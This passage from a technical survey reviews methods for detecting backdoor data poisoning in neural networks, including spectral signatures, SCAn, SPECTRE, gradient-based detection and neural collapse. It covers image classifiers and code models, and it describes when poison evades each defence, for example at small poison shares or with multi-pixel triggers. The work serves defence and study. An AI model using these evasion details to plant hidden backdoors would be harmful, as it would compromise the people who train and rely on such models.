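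The full results cover 18 backdoors. With 250 poisoned images per backdoor, the method missed 116 of 4,500 (2.6%). Of those misses, 113 came from the six backdoors with attack success rates below 90%. The method therefore did worst where the network had learned the trigger least well, which is also where a miss does the least harm. With 500 poisoned images per backdoor, it missed 19 of 9,000. On VGG, a network with a different design, it missed 47 of 9,000.

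### The singular values

For two of the attacks, Tran and colleagues published the three largest singular values with and without the poison.

| Images in the class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both cases, the second and third values with poison are close to the first and second without it. The poison seems to have added a new top direction and pushed the old ones down one place, much as the formula for Σ_mix predicts.

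These data also show whether the lemma's condition holds. Adding poison moves the class average by ε‖Δ‖, which was 6.19 for the birds. Tran and colleagues do not state the number of poisoned images in these two cases, but 500 fits the singular values and 250 does not. With 500, the planes' mean is about 68 from the birds' mean. The standard deviation of the birds along their principal direction is 1,194/√5,000, or about 17, so the lemma requires a distance of about 137, twice the actual distance. For the cars and cats, the distance is about 81 and the lemma requires 117. Yet the method missed at most seven poisoned images in any of the ResNet attacks with 500, so it works well even when the lemma's condition is not met.

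The same arithmetic suggests that the method would miss a small enough amount of poison. Clean birds have a variance of about 285 along their principal direction. With 500 planes, the top variance is about 473, of which about 383 comes from the gap between the means. If the planes stayed equally far away, the variance along the line between the means would be about 300 with 250 planes and about 200 with 125. With 125 planes, the principal direction would therefore be one in which clean birds differ from each other, and the planes would no longer stand out along it.

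*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports a failure of this kind with a one-pixel trigger on trucks labelled as deer. With 500 poisoned images, removal and retraining cut attack success from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, they only cut it from 89% to 88%. With 125, attack success rose from 63% to 83% because the method had discarded clean deer images and left the poison in place. Tran and colleagues had removed nearly all the poison with 250 poisoned images, so the smallest amount the method can handle varies between attacks.

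### Why simpler measurements fail, and which layer to use

Tran and colleagues compared several ways of scoring 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, and only scores along the principal direction of the network's features separated the two groups clearly. The same calculation failed on raw pixels, because clean photographs of one class already differ greatly and a one-pixel trigger changes at most three of an image's 3,072 numbers. The calculation also failed when they trained without the random flips and shifts that move the trigger around. Their explanation is that the network amplifies the trigger because it strongly predicts the label.

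The length of the feature vector partly separated the groups, with a large overlap. Length ignores direction, so it can miss most of a shift. Adding the planes to the birds moved the class average by 6.19 but changed its length only from 78.75 to 78.86.

Scores along a random direction did not work either. Hayase and colleagues report that this network's feature vectors have 4,096 numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the line between the means, so on average it captures only about a 64th of the distance between them.

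The method removed the backdoor when it used representations from any of several later layers. Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last residual unit, where it found the most poison on average. One more residual unit and the pooling step come between that unit and h(x), the input to the final linear layer. Their results therefore show that poisoned data can be distinguished from clean data near the end of the network, but not necessarily in h(x).

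### Classes with natural subgroups

NIPS 2018 accepted *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* and published the reviews. Two reviewers worried that if a class contains distinct kinds of image, such as a mammal class with bears, dogs and cats, the principal direction might separate those natural groups.

Tran and colleagues tested a milder case by merging cats and dogs into a class of pets. They poisoned it with triggered cars in eight runs, and the method missed no poisoned images. In eight more runs they labelled triggered pets as cars, and the method missed at most six. One reviewer was still not persuaded after the researchers' reply and wanted tests on more sharply divided data. Both reviewers also asked how an attacker might evade the defence, which the experiments do not address.

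### Guessing the amount of poison

Unlike Activation Clustering, which can conclude that a class is clean, Spectral Signatures always removes a number of examples based on the defender's guess of how many are poisoned. If the defender correctly assumes 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 but does not know the target class, the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. Even if it finds all the poison, it discards 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the clean data. With 500 poisoned images, it discards 14%.

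*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) points out that the 2018 evaluation assumed the defender knew the target class. In that case the defense discards only 125 or 250 clean images, so the good accuracy of the retrained networks does not show how much the full procedure would reduce accuracy.

A wrong guess at the poison share makes this worse. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets the expected share to 33% by default and keeps the multiplier of 1.5. With these settings, the method discards almost half of every class. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, the method flagged about a tenth of a training set that contained no poison.

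A large share of poison makes the scores less useful, even if the defender guesses the share correctly. The score measures distance from the class average, which moves towards the poisoned examples as their share grows. Along the line between the means, a typical clean example lies ε‖Δ‖ from the average and a typical poisoned one lies (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from it. If a tenth of the class is poison, the poisoned examples are nine times as far away as the clean ones. If a third is poison, they are twice as far, and if half is poison, the distances are equal and the squared scores no longer separate the groups.

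This probably explains a result that Tamang reports as unexplained. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.811 and then 0.545 as the poison rose from 1% to 5% and then 10% of the whole training set (9%, 33% and 50% of the target class). AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5.

Part of the decline comes from how Tamang calculates the score. Tamang ranks each image within its own class but computes the AUROC from these ranks across all ten classes, so the top-ranked images of clean classes count as errors. Even a perfect ranking of the target class would score only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. After correcting for this, the AUROC within the target class is roughly 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58. The method still worked well when a third of the class was poison and failed only when half of it was.

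### When one direction is not enough

The algorithm assumes that the poison shows up along the principal direction, which often seems to be untrue for larger image collections. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that the algorithm removed less than half of the poison on ILSVRC2012, a version of the ImageNet photographs, and less than 30% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi met the same difficulty with networks that read a computer program and suggest a name for it. Their triggers were pieces of code that never run, either the same piece every time or one drawn at random from a small grammar. Such triggers vary more than a coloured pixel, and may affect the features in several directions. They therefore replaced v with the top k singular vectors, stacked as the rows of a matrix V, and scored each example by the length of its projection onto all of them:

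s(x_i) = ‖V(R(x_i) − R̂)‖

Using more than one direction often found much more poison, especially when poison was rare, although the improvement was not steady as the number of directions, k, grew. They settled on k = 10. The choice of layer mattered at least as much. In one network with 5% poison and a fixed trigger, the method found 17.6% of the poison from the encoder's average output and 96.9% from the context vectors, which are the weighted summaries the network uses to produce each word of its answer.

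In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tried 28 settings against nine attacks on newer code models. They considered it impractical to assume that a defender knows the poison rate, so they removed a fixed 10% or 15% of the data. With 1% poison, average attack success fell to 10.8% in settings with ten or more directions but stayed at 97.8% in those with one to three. With 5% and 10% poison, fewer directions did slightly better on average, but the differences were smaller than the margins of error.

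The best setting beat the usual one in six of the nine attacks, sometimes by a wide margin. Against random code triggers at 5% poison, attack success after retraining fell from 100% to 4.3%. At 10% poison, however, the same kind of trigger still worked 99% of the time even with the best setting. Le and colleagues also found the best settings by retraining the model and testing it with the known trigger. A defender does not have the trigger, so could not choose a setting this way.

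## 2019–2021: Modelling clean features so that weaker poison shows

The 2018 detectors work best when poison changes the features more than clean examples differ from each other. Clean images of one class can differ a lot, for example in pose, lighting and background, and a trigger may shift the features by less than that. Scoring with more directions only partly helps, because the directions in which clean examples vary most still contribute the largest squared distances. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tried to solve this by estimating how clean features vary, then measuring each example against that estimate.

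### An example with two directions

Suppose a class has 100 examples with two features each. The 95 clean examples centre on (0, 0), with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The five poisoned examples have the same spread but centre on (0, 8). That is 8 standard deviations from the clean average along the second axis, so they would be easy to spot along that axis.

The formula for the covariance of a mixture gives the whole class a variance of 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 8² = 4.04 along the second axis. The variance along the first axis is still 100, so the first axis is the principal direction. Poisoned and clean examples have the same distribution along that axis, so scores along it are no better than guessing.

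K-means fails for the same reason. Splitting off the poison lowers the total squared distance from points to their cluster centres by (95 × 5 / 100) × 8² = 304, while splitting the class in half along the first axis lowers it by about 6,400.

Whitening solves both problems. It rescales the features so that clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction:

h̃ = Σ_clean^(−1/2) (h − μ_clean)

Here this means dividing the first feature by 10. The class then has a variance of 1 along the first axis and 4.04 along the second, so the second axis becomes the principal direction. Separating the poison still lowers the k-means total by 304, but cutting the class in half now lowers it by only about 64.

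The rescaling has to use the covariance of the clean examples alone. If the defender uses all 100 examples, whitening also divides the second feature by √4.04, or about 2. The class then has a variance of exactly 1 in both directions, so there is no principal direction to find. The defender therefore has to estimate how clean data vary before knowing which data are clean. Tang and colleagues get this estimate from a small verified set, and Hayase and colleagues get it from the contaminated data.

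### How much the trigger decides

Before building their detector, Tang and colleagues measured how much a backdoored network relies on the trigger alone. They pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to none of the 43 classes of German traffic signs. Even when all 200 poisoned training images came from one source class, the network assigned 98.7% of these images to the target class. With more poisoned images or more source classes, the share was between 99.1% and 100%.

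By contrast, only slightly more than half of triggered signs went to the target class. The logit gap probably explains the difference. A real sign gives its own class a lead that the trigger has to overcome, while a random image is less likely to give any class a large lead.

The number of source classes mattered more than the number of poisoned images. With 2,000 poisoned images from ten source classes, the network classified 95.8% of all triggered signs as the target class, compared with 67.1% when the 2,000 images came from one class. Tang and colleagues conclude that the network recognises the trigger separately from the sign and uses it as a second basis for predicting the target class.

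These tests concern predictions, so they do not show where triggered images lie in feature space. A plot of the first two principal directions gives some evidence that triggered images from two source classes overlap but lie apart from clean images of the target class. Poison tied to one source class blends in better with the clean images because its features depend on the image's content as well as the trigger.

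### SCAn: the same variation in every class

Tang and colleagues' detector, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer or SCAn, treats the features of an example as the sum of two parts:

r = μ_t + ε

The identity μ_t is the same for every example of class t. The variation ε differs between examples, but Tang and colleagues assume it follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for instance, the identity would cover a person's lasting facial features, and the variation smiles and poses, which are common to everyone.

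The method works as follows:

1. Compute the features of a verified clean set and of all the training examples.
2. Use the clean set to estimate two covariance matrices, S_μ for the identities and S_ε for the variation.
3. For each class in the training data, estimate a single identity.
4. Divide the class into two groups, each with its own identity but with the same variation.
5. Flag the class if two groups describe it far better than one, compared with the other classes.

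Step 2 is difficult because the defender sees only the sum of identity and variation. Tang and colleagues use expectation-maximization. It starts with provisional covariance matrices and uses them to compute the expected identity of each class and the variation of each example. It then recalculates the matrices from those values and repeats.

With a single feature, the estimated identity of a class with m examples and average r̄ is

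μ = r̄ × m s_μ / (m s_μ + s_ε)

where s_μ and s_ε are the variances of identity and variation. For a class with many examples this is almost exactly the average. For a class with few, it lies closer to zero, which the model takes as the average identity.

S_ε is much easier to estimate because all classes share it. The traffic-sign network has 512 features, so S_ε has 131,328 distinct entries. A clean set of 10% of the training data contains about 3,900 images, or about 91 per class. That is far too few to estimate a separate matrix for each class, but all 3,900 images can be used to estimate a shared one.

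The assumption is only approximately true. In a large collection of faces, Tang and colleagues found that classes containing both baby and adult photographs of the same person looked more suspicious than other clean classes, but much less suspicious than poisoned ones.

### Testing one group against two

To divide a class in step 4, SCAn first assigns the class's examples to two groups at random. It then estimates each group's identity, moves every example to the group with the nearer identity, and repeats until the groups stop changing. This is k-means, except that SCAn measures squared distance as (r − μ)ᵀ S_ε⁻¹ (r − μ), which is ordinary squared distance after whitening with S_ε.

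The likelihood-ratio test then compares how probable the features are under each description. Twice the logarithm of the ratio simplifies to

J = Σ_i [(r_i − μ_t)ᵀ S_ε⁻¹ (r_i − μ_t) − (r_i − μ_j)ᵀ S_ε⁻¹ (r_i − μ_j)]

where μ_t is the identity of the undivided class and μ_j is the identity of the group that contains example i. J is therefore the drop in total squared distance when one group becomes two. If each identity is the average of its group, J is the k-means quantity (n₁n₂/n) × d², with d measured after whitening. For the two-axis example, J is about 304. For a clean class of the same size with those two features, it would be about 64.

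Even a clean class has a positive J, so SCAn compares each class with the others. It first standardises J using the number of extra parameters in the two-group model. It then takes the standardised value's distance from the median over all classes and divides it by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme classes hardly affect. SCAn flags a class as suspicious if the result, J*, exceeds e², or about 7.39.

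This comparison needs several classes, most of them clean. With only two classes, both are equally far from the median, so both get a J* of 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, however much poison one of them contains. Tang and colleagues tested a two-class dataset of dogs and fish, with 70 feature-collision images among the dogs. They report a far higher J for the dogs, but the J* rule could not have flagged the dog class.

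### What SCAn detected

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with Activation Clustering on 1,376 traffic-sign networks with ordinary backdoors, covering every target class, and on 320 CIFAR-10 networks. They repeated the comparison with source-specific backdoors. SCAn used 1,000 clean images from the test set. Each false positive rate below is the share of clean classes that a method flags when it catches 99% of the poisoned classes.

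| Method | Traffic signs, ordinary | Traffic signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 90.6% | 0% | 47.8% |

Both methods detected ordinary backdoors perfectly, so SCAn's advantage is entirely in detecting source-specific ones. SCAn also worked on the larger ILSVRC2012 photographs and on faces, where J* was orders of magnitude higher for the target class than for clean classes.

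Poison made up a large share of the target class in these tests. The source-specific attacks on traffic signs added 800 poisoned images, and an average class has 912 clean ones, so nearly half of a typical target class was poison. On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 poisoned images made up a sixth of the target class. The results therefore show that SCAn can find poison that blends in, but they don't establish whether it can do so when poison is rare.

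SCAn can also check inputs one at a time once a model is in use, by updating the two groups with each new image. At first it has too few triggered images to form a second group, and Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 to be reliable.

### How much clean data SCAn needs

Tang and colleagues used a clean set of 10% of the data in their main tests, but the target class still stood out when they reduced this to 0.3%. SCAn also kept working until poison made up more than 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class. It tolerated much more poison than the detector Zeng and colleagues tested, which a single poisoned image defeated.

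SCAn needs more clean data when an attack targets several classes at once. With a clean set of 1%, it began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. With 18%, it could handle 21 target classes out of 43. If an attack targets more than half of the classes, the comparison with the median no longer works, but the attack is also easier to notice. On ILSVRC2012, such an attack reduced the network's ordinary accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

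### SPECTRE: estimating clean variation from contaminated data

Hayase and colleagues found that poison often differs from clean data along directions in which clean data vary little, as in the two-axis example. Their method, SPECTRE, whitens the features without any verified examples. It assumes that the defender can estimate the number of poisoned examples, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data and record its features at a chosen layer.
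2. Project the features of a class onto their top k principal directions.
3. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a method that tolerates some poison.
4. Whiten all the examples with these estimates.
5. Give each example a quantum-entropy score.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

Step 3 uses an existing estimator from robust statistics. It subtracts examples from each other in pairs, so that their unknown mean cancels out, and computes the ordinary covariance of these differences. It then looks for a quadratic function of the features, such as squared position along some direction, that varies more than it would if the data followed a bell curve with that covariance. If it finds one, it sets aside the examples for which the function has the most extreme values and starts again. After estimating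 the covariance, it uses a similar procedure to estimate the mean.

Setting examples aside affects only these estimates. SPECTRE still scores every example in step 5.

### Why the number of directions matters

Each feature vector in the CIFAR-10 experiments has 4,096 dimensions, but each class has only 5,000 clean examples. A covariance matrix of that size has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The theory behind the robust estimator requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the share of poison. For 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is about 6.7 billion examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

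Projecting onto k directions reduces the number of examples needed, but by the same formula 20 directions would still require about 160,000. The guarantee therefore does not cover these experiments, and the case for SPECTRE depends on how well it works in practice.

If k is too small, the projection can discard the direction that separates the poison from the clean data. In the two-axis example, keeping only the top direction would remove the poison signal entirely. If k is too large, the projection includes directions in which clean data have many extreme values, and the estimator can wrongly treat these values as poison.

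No single value of k suited every attack. One clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images required a k of at most about 55, while an attack with two pixel triggers and 31 poisoned images required at least 85. But the second attack was harmless, because its backdoor worked on only 0.2% of triggered test images.

Hayase and colleagues therefore choose k automatically. For each candidate value, they run SPECTRE, remove the suspects, and whiten the whole class with the covariance of the remaining examples. They keep the k that gives the highest average score. If the removed examples were poison, the remaining ones give a good estimate of clean variation, and the poison lies far outside it.

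| Choice of k | Average share of poison removed | Lowest share in any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Automatic | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible for each attack | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The same calculation also picks the target class by taking the class with the highest average score. This choice was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33%. SPECTRE therefore removes examples from only one class, while the method of Tran and colleagues removes them from all ten. But some class always has the highest score, so SPECTRE removes examples even when the dataset contains no poison.

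### Quantum-entropy scores

After whitening, there are two obvious ways to score an example. Its squared length combines all directions equally, while its squared position along the principal direction ignores all but one. The quantum-entropy score lies between them:

τ_i = h̃_iᵀ Q h̃_i / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q. A direction with variance λ gets the weight exp(α(λ − 1) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)). Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, which gives the principal direction a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and a direction with a variance of 1, as expected for clean data, a weight of 1. All directions count equally when α = 0, and only the principal direction counts in the limit as α goes to infinity.

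They compared five values of α on attacks with one, two or three pixel triggers. In the attacks with several triggers, each poisoned training image carries one of the pixels, and all the pixels appear together at test time. The table gives the number of poisoned images left after removal.

| Attack | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisoned | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
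| Two pixels, 250 poisoned | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 poisoned | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, the 500 poisoned images with one trigger varied widely in many directions. The principal direction was about 36 degrees from the line between the clean and poisoned means, and using it alone missed 118 images. In the last row, by contrast, the 62 poisoned images with three triggers stood out along only one direction, so giving the others equal weight mostly added noise.

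The comparison supports an intermediate value of α, though the exact numbers are uncertain. For the two-pixel attack, Hayase and colleagues' full results list 13 missed images, not 30, with α = 4.

### Finding poison that the 2018 method missed

In the attack where the 2018 method had failed with 250 poisoned images, a single pixel on trucks labelled as deer, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by the 2018 method | Attack success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
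|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |

When about 64 to 256 images were poisoned, the backdoor worked and the 2018 method failed, but SPECTRE still removed nearly all the poison. Hayase and colleagues trained each network only once, so small differences between the success rates may be due to chance.

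The gap was just as wide for other triggers. With faint stripes across the whole image and 500 poisoned images, the 2018 method found 19 of them and SPECTRE found 493. After retraining, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time with the 2018 method and 0.4% with SPECTRE. In one clean-label attack, 62 poisoned images were enough to make the backdoor work 85.6% of the time. SPECTRE found all 62, and the 2018 method found none.

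Hayase and colleagues also tested a version of Activation Clustering, which found only 54 of the 250 poisoned images in the one-pixel attack. Like many later tests, this version used PCA. It then removed a fixed number of examples at random from the cluster with the larger share of poison. Choosing the cluster this way helped the method, but removing a fixed number could leave poison behind if the cluster was larger than that number. The comparison is therefore a weak test of the original method.

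A further experiment confirmed that the robust estimate is necessary. With three pixel triggers and 250 poisoned images, the method found none without whitening, 119 when it whitened with the ordinary covariance of the whole class, and 245 with the robust estimate. Against some of the clean-label attacks, however, it found every poisoned image even without whitening.

### Where SPECTRE failed

Results were less consistent when Hayase and colleagues changed the source and target classes. With one pixel trigger, SPECTRE still removed at least 94% of the poison for every pair. With three triggers and 125 poisoned images, it removed none of the deer labelled as automobiles and only one of the dogs labelled as cats. The dog-to-cat backdoor worked on 53% of triggered images before the defence and 67% afterwards.

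SPECTRE did not always work better when there was more poison. With 500 aeroplanes labelled as trucks and three triggers, it removed 374 images, but the backdoor still worked 58% of the time. Hayase and colleagues write in their abstract that the method completely removes backdoors whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but cases like this one contradict that claim. They suspect that the network had merged the features of poisoned and clean images before the layer they examined. If so, better statistics at that layer would not help, and the defender would have to look at an earlier one.

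### A guarantee for whitened features

SPECTRE came without a proof that it finds poison. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, supplied one for an idealised case in which clean and poisoned features each follow a bell curve. If Δ is the difference between the two means, their condition is

‖Σ_clean^(−1/2) Δ‖ ≥ c √(log(1/ε) + ξ)

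where c is a constant and ξ limits how widely the poison varies relative to clean data. When this holds and there are enough examples, removal cuts the share of poison from ε to a multiple of a higher power of ε, such as ε³.

The left side is the distance between the means after whitening, so a large clean variance in one direction no longer raises the required distance. The required distance also grows more slowly as poison becomes rarer. Going from 5% poison to 1% multiplies it by about 2.2 in the 2018 lemma, but by only about 1.24 here if ξ is left out. Wang and colleagues do not give a value for c, so a defender cannot use the condition to determine whether a particular attack is detectable.

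The proof also requires ξ to be below 1, which means that poisoned examples vary less than clean ones in every direction. SPECTRE removed all the poison in the attack with one pixel and 500 poisoned images, even though that poison violated this condition by varying more than the clean data in many directions.

Wang and colleagues also tested SPECTRE in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. With 3% of the devices malicious, attack success still approached 100% over 12,000 rounds of training, because SPECTRE missed a little poison each time. Removing nearly all the poison is enough when a model is retrained once, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but may not be enough when it trains continuously.

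### Using gradients instead of features

*Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) describes a related method that looks for the principal direction of input gradients instead of features. These gradients measure how much the training loss would change if each pixel of an image changed slightly. Chan and Ong expect them to be large where the trigger is, because the neurons in a backdoored network that respond only to the trigger need large weights to override the rest of the image.

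The gradients of a single image are too noisy to reveal the trigger, so Chan and Ong take the principal direction of the gradients of all images in a class. This direction has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image, and in their experiments it resembled the trigger. They then project each image's gradient onto this direction and fit a mixture of two bell curves to the projections. Clean images cluster around zero and poisoned ones lie further away. They identify the target class as the one whose two curves differ most.

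The experiments covered nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, each with 500 poisoned images. The trigger was either a single pixel or a faint overlay of another photograph. The method identified the target class in all 18 attacks. It found 84–100% of the poison and wrongly flagged at most 3.2% of the clean images in the target class. Activation Clustering found between 6% and 97% of the poison, and for some pairs it flagged half of the clean images.

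After detection, Chan and Ong relabel the poisoned images with their source class. They also add the recovered trigger pattern to images of other classes so that the network learns to ignore it. They then retrain for one epoch. After retraining, the one-pixel attacks succeeded 0–6.1% of the time, similar to the 0–7.2% after using the 2018 method of Tran and colleagues.

Chan and Ong prove that the principal direction matches the trigger's signal for any positive amount of poison, but they assume that the noise in the gradients has equal variance in every direction. Without that assumption, a direction in which clean gradients vary strongly can hide the trigger, just as it does for features in the two-axis example. They subtract the class average but do not whiten the gradients, and they did not test amounts of poison as small as those in the SPECTRE experiments.

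### What each method assumes about clean data

| Method | Verified clean examples | Amount of poison | Assumption about clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | Needed, from 0.3% of the data in the easiest tests | Not needed | Features vary in the same way in every class |
| SPECTRE | Not needed | Estimate needed | Most features in a class roughly follow a bell curve |
| Chan and Ong | Not needed | Not needed | Gradient noise is about equal in every direction |

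If a defender has some trustworthy images, SCAn has the advantage of being able to conclude that a whole dataset is clean. It is less suitable when some classes vary more than others or when there are few classes. SPECTRE treats each class separately, so the classes don't have to be alike, but it has to estimate what clean data look like from data that may be largely poisoned. This becomes harder as the share of poison grows, even though the poison itself becomes more prominent.

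Neither method was dependable against newer attacks when Yang and colleagues tested them on three datasets in 2026. SCAn detected 40–66% of the poisoned images on average, and SPECTRE detected 66–86% even when given the target class and the number of poisoned images.

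## 2020–2026: Why poisoned examples separate in feature space

All the detectors described so far rely on poisoned examples lying apart from clean ones with the same label in feature space, but their inventors explained this separation only informally. Since 2020, researchers have tested these explanations with measurements and small mathematical models. They have also found that training can push the features of a class so close together that poisoned examples should not separate at all.

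### Two explanations

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) describes two common explanations, one of which comes from Tran and colleagues. To classify a truck image containing the trigger as a deer, the network has to outweigh the image's truck features, so it learns a very strong signal for the trigger. Only poisoned images carry this signal, which separates them from clean images in feature space.

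The other explanation is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue instead of the content people would use. On this view, the network learns a separate rule for poisoned images, based only on the trigger.

These explanations predict different features. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to trucks and cats and labels them as deer. If the trigger adds a strong signal δ to the features and leaves the content's contribution unchanged, triggered trucks have mean μ_truck + δ and triggered cats have mean μ_cat + δ. The two groups are as far apart as clean trucks and clean cats, and each varies as much as it would without the trigger. Triggered deer also shift by δ. If the network instead relies only on the trigger, triggered trucks, cats and deer should all have nearly the same features.

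Neither explanation predicts how far poisoned examples will be from clean deer in feature space, because a strong signal or a separate rule could give triggered trucks the features of deer.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined what happens when training continues after a network already classifies almost all its training data correctly. They trained three types of network on seven image collections, with equal numbers of images per class. As training went on, the networks approached a state with four properties:

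1. The features of every training example shrink to the mean of its class.
2. Measured from the average of all class means, the class means have equal lengths and are equally spaced, at the widest possible angles.
3. The weight vector of each class in the final linear layer points in the same direction as its centred class mean, with the same ratio of lengths for every class.
4. The network predicts the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

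The angle in the second property follows from the centring. Let m_c be the centred mean of class c, R the common length and q the common cosine. The C centred means add up to zero, so

0 = ‖Σ_c m_c‖² = C R² + C(C − 1) R² q

which gives q = −1/(C − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, with a cosine of −1/2. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and any two class means are about 1.49R apart.

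Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two properties imply the others if the final linear layer is optimal for the features it receives. The link between the last two is simple. If μ_G is the average of the class means, then

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2 m_c · (h − μ_G) + ‖m_c‖²

The first and last terms are the same for every class, so the nearest class mean also has the largest dot product. Since the weights are proportional to m_c, that class has the largest logit.

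### Why complete collapse would hide the poison

Collapse depends on the label an example has in training, whether or not that label is correct. If every example labelled "deer" shrinks to one point, the trucks with triggers shrink to it too. The shift δ is then exactly μ_deer − μ_truck, and the distance between the poisoned trucks and the clean deer is zero. Complete collapse also removes the variation in the null space of W that could otherwise separate examples with equal logits, so no detector that uses only h(x) could find the poisoned examples.

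Detectors therefore depend on collapse being incomplete. They can still work when it is far advanced, because detection depends on the distance between poisoned and clean examples relative to their spread. In the lemma of Tran and colleagues, halving both the distance and the standard deviations does not affect whether the two groups can be separated. Collapse hides the poisoned examples only if that distance shrinks faster than the spread of the clean examples.

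Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that structure within a class can survive apparent feature collapse. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until the features appeared to have collapsed. Clustering the small remaining variation recovered the original ten classes. Poisoned examples with changed labels also form a hidden subclass, so they might stay distinct in the same way. However, each subclass in this experiment was half of its class, while poison may be only a few per cent.

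Collapse is also mainly a property of training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) finds collapse in training images but not in test images with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A detector that checks new inputs may therefore have more variation to use than one that checks the training set.

### Collapse in backdoored networks

Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, argue that backdoors conflict with collapse. A collapsed network treats all classes symmetrically, while a backdoor sends images from every class to one target. They compared clean and backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and German traffic signs, using these measures:

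- the spread within classes relative to the spread between class means
- how much the lengths of the class means, or of the weight vectors, vary (standard deviation divided by mean)
- the largest difference between any pair's cosine and −1/(C − 1)
- the squared distance between the matrix of weights and the matrix of centred class means, after scaling both to length 1
- how often the final linear layer disagrees with the nearest-mean rule

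All of them are zero in complete collapse. The table shows some of the results, with the share of poisoned images at the top of each column.

| Measure | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 5% | Signs, clean | Signs, 5% | Signs, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes | 0.892 | 0.883 | 0.157 | 1.348 | 5.062 |
| Variation in length of means | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.178 |
| Variation in length of weights | 0.009 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.280 |
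| Largest cosine error, means | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.072 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Mismatch of weights and means | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.238 |
| Disagreement with nearest mean | 0% | 0.01% | 0% | 1.7% | 16.8% |

Gu, Javidi and colleagues report that every backdoored network was weaker on at least one measure. This is weak evidence, because retraining a clean network would probably also make at least one of several measures slightly worse. The size of the effects is better evidence. On traffic signs, 5% poison increased the relative spread within classes about ninefold. On CIFAR-100, it made the weight vectors' lengths vary about six times as much. But on CIFAR-10, where researchers have tested most detectors, neither the spread within classes nor the disagreement with the nearest mean changed significantly.

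The amount of poison may explain part of these effects. The attack moved a share of every other class into the target class, so 5% poison on CIFAR-100 added about 2,475 triggered images to the target class's 500 clean ones. On traffic signs, 20% poison would make up almost nine tenths of an average target class. The clean comparison networks had no such oversized class, so some of the lost symmetry could come from unequal class sizes, regardless of the trigger.

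Weaker collapse also does not mean that poisoned images are separated from clean ones. The last measure weights all 43 sign classes equally, so the target class could contribute at most 2.3 percentage points of the 16.8%, and the rest must come from images in other classes. The attack disturbed features across the whole network, and these averages do not isolate the distance between poisoned and clean images of the target class.

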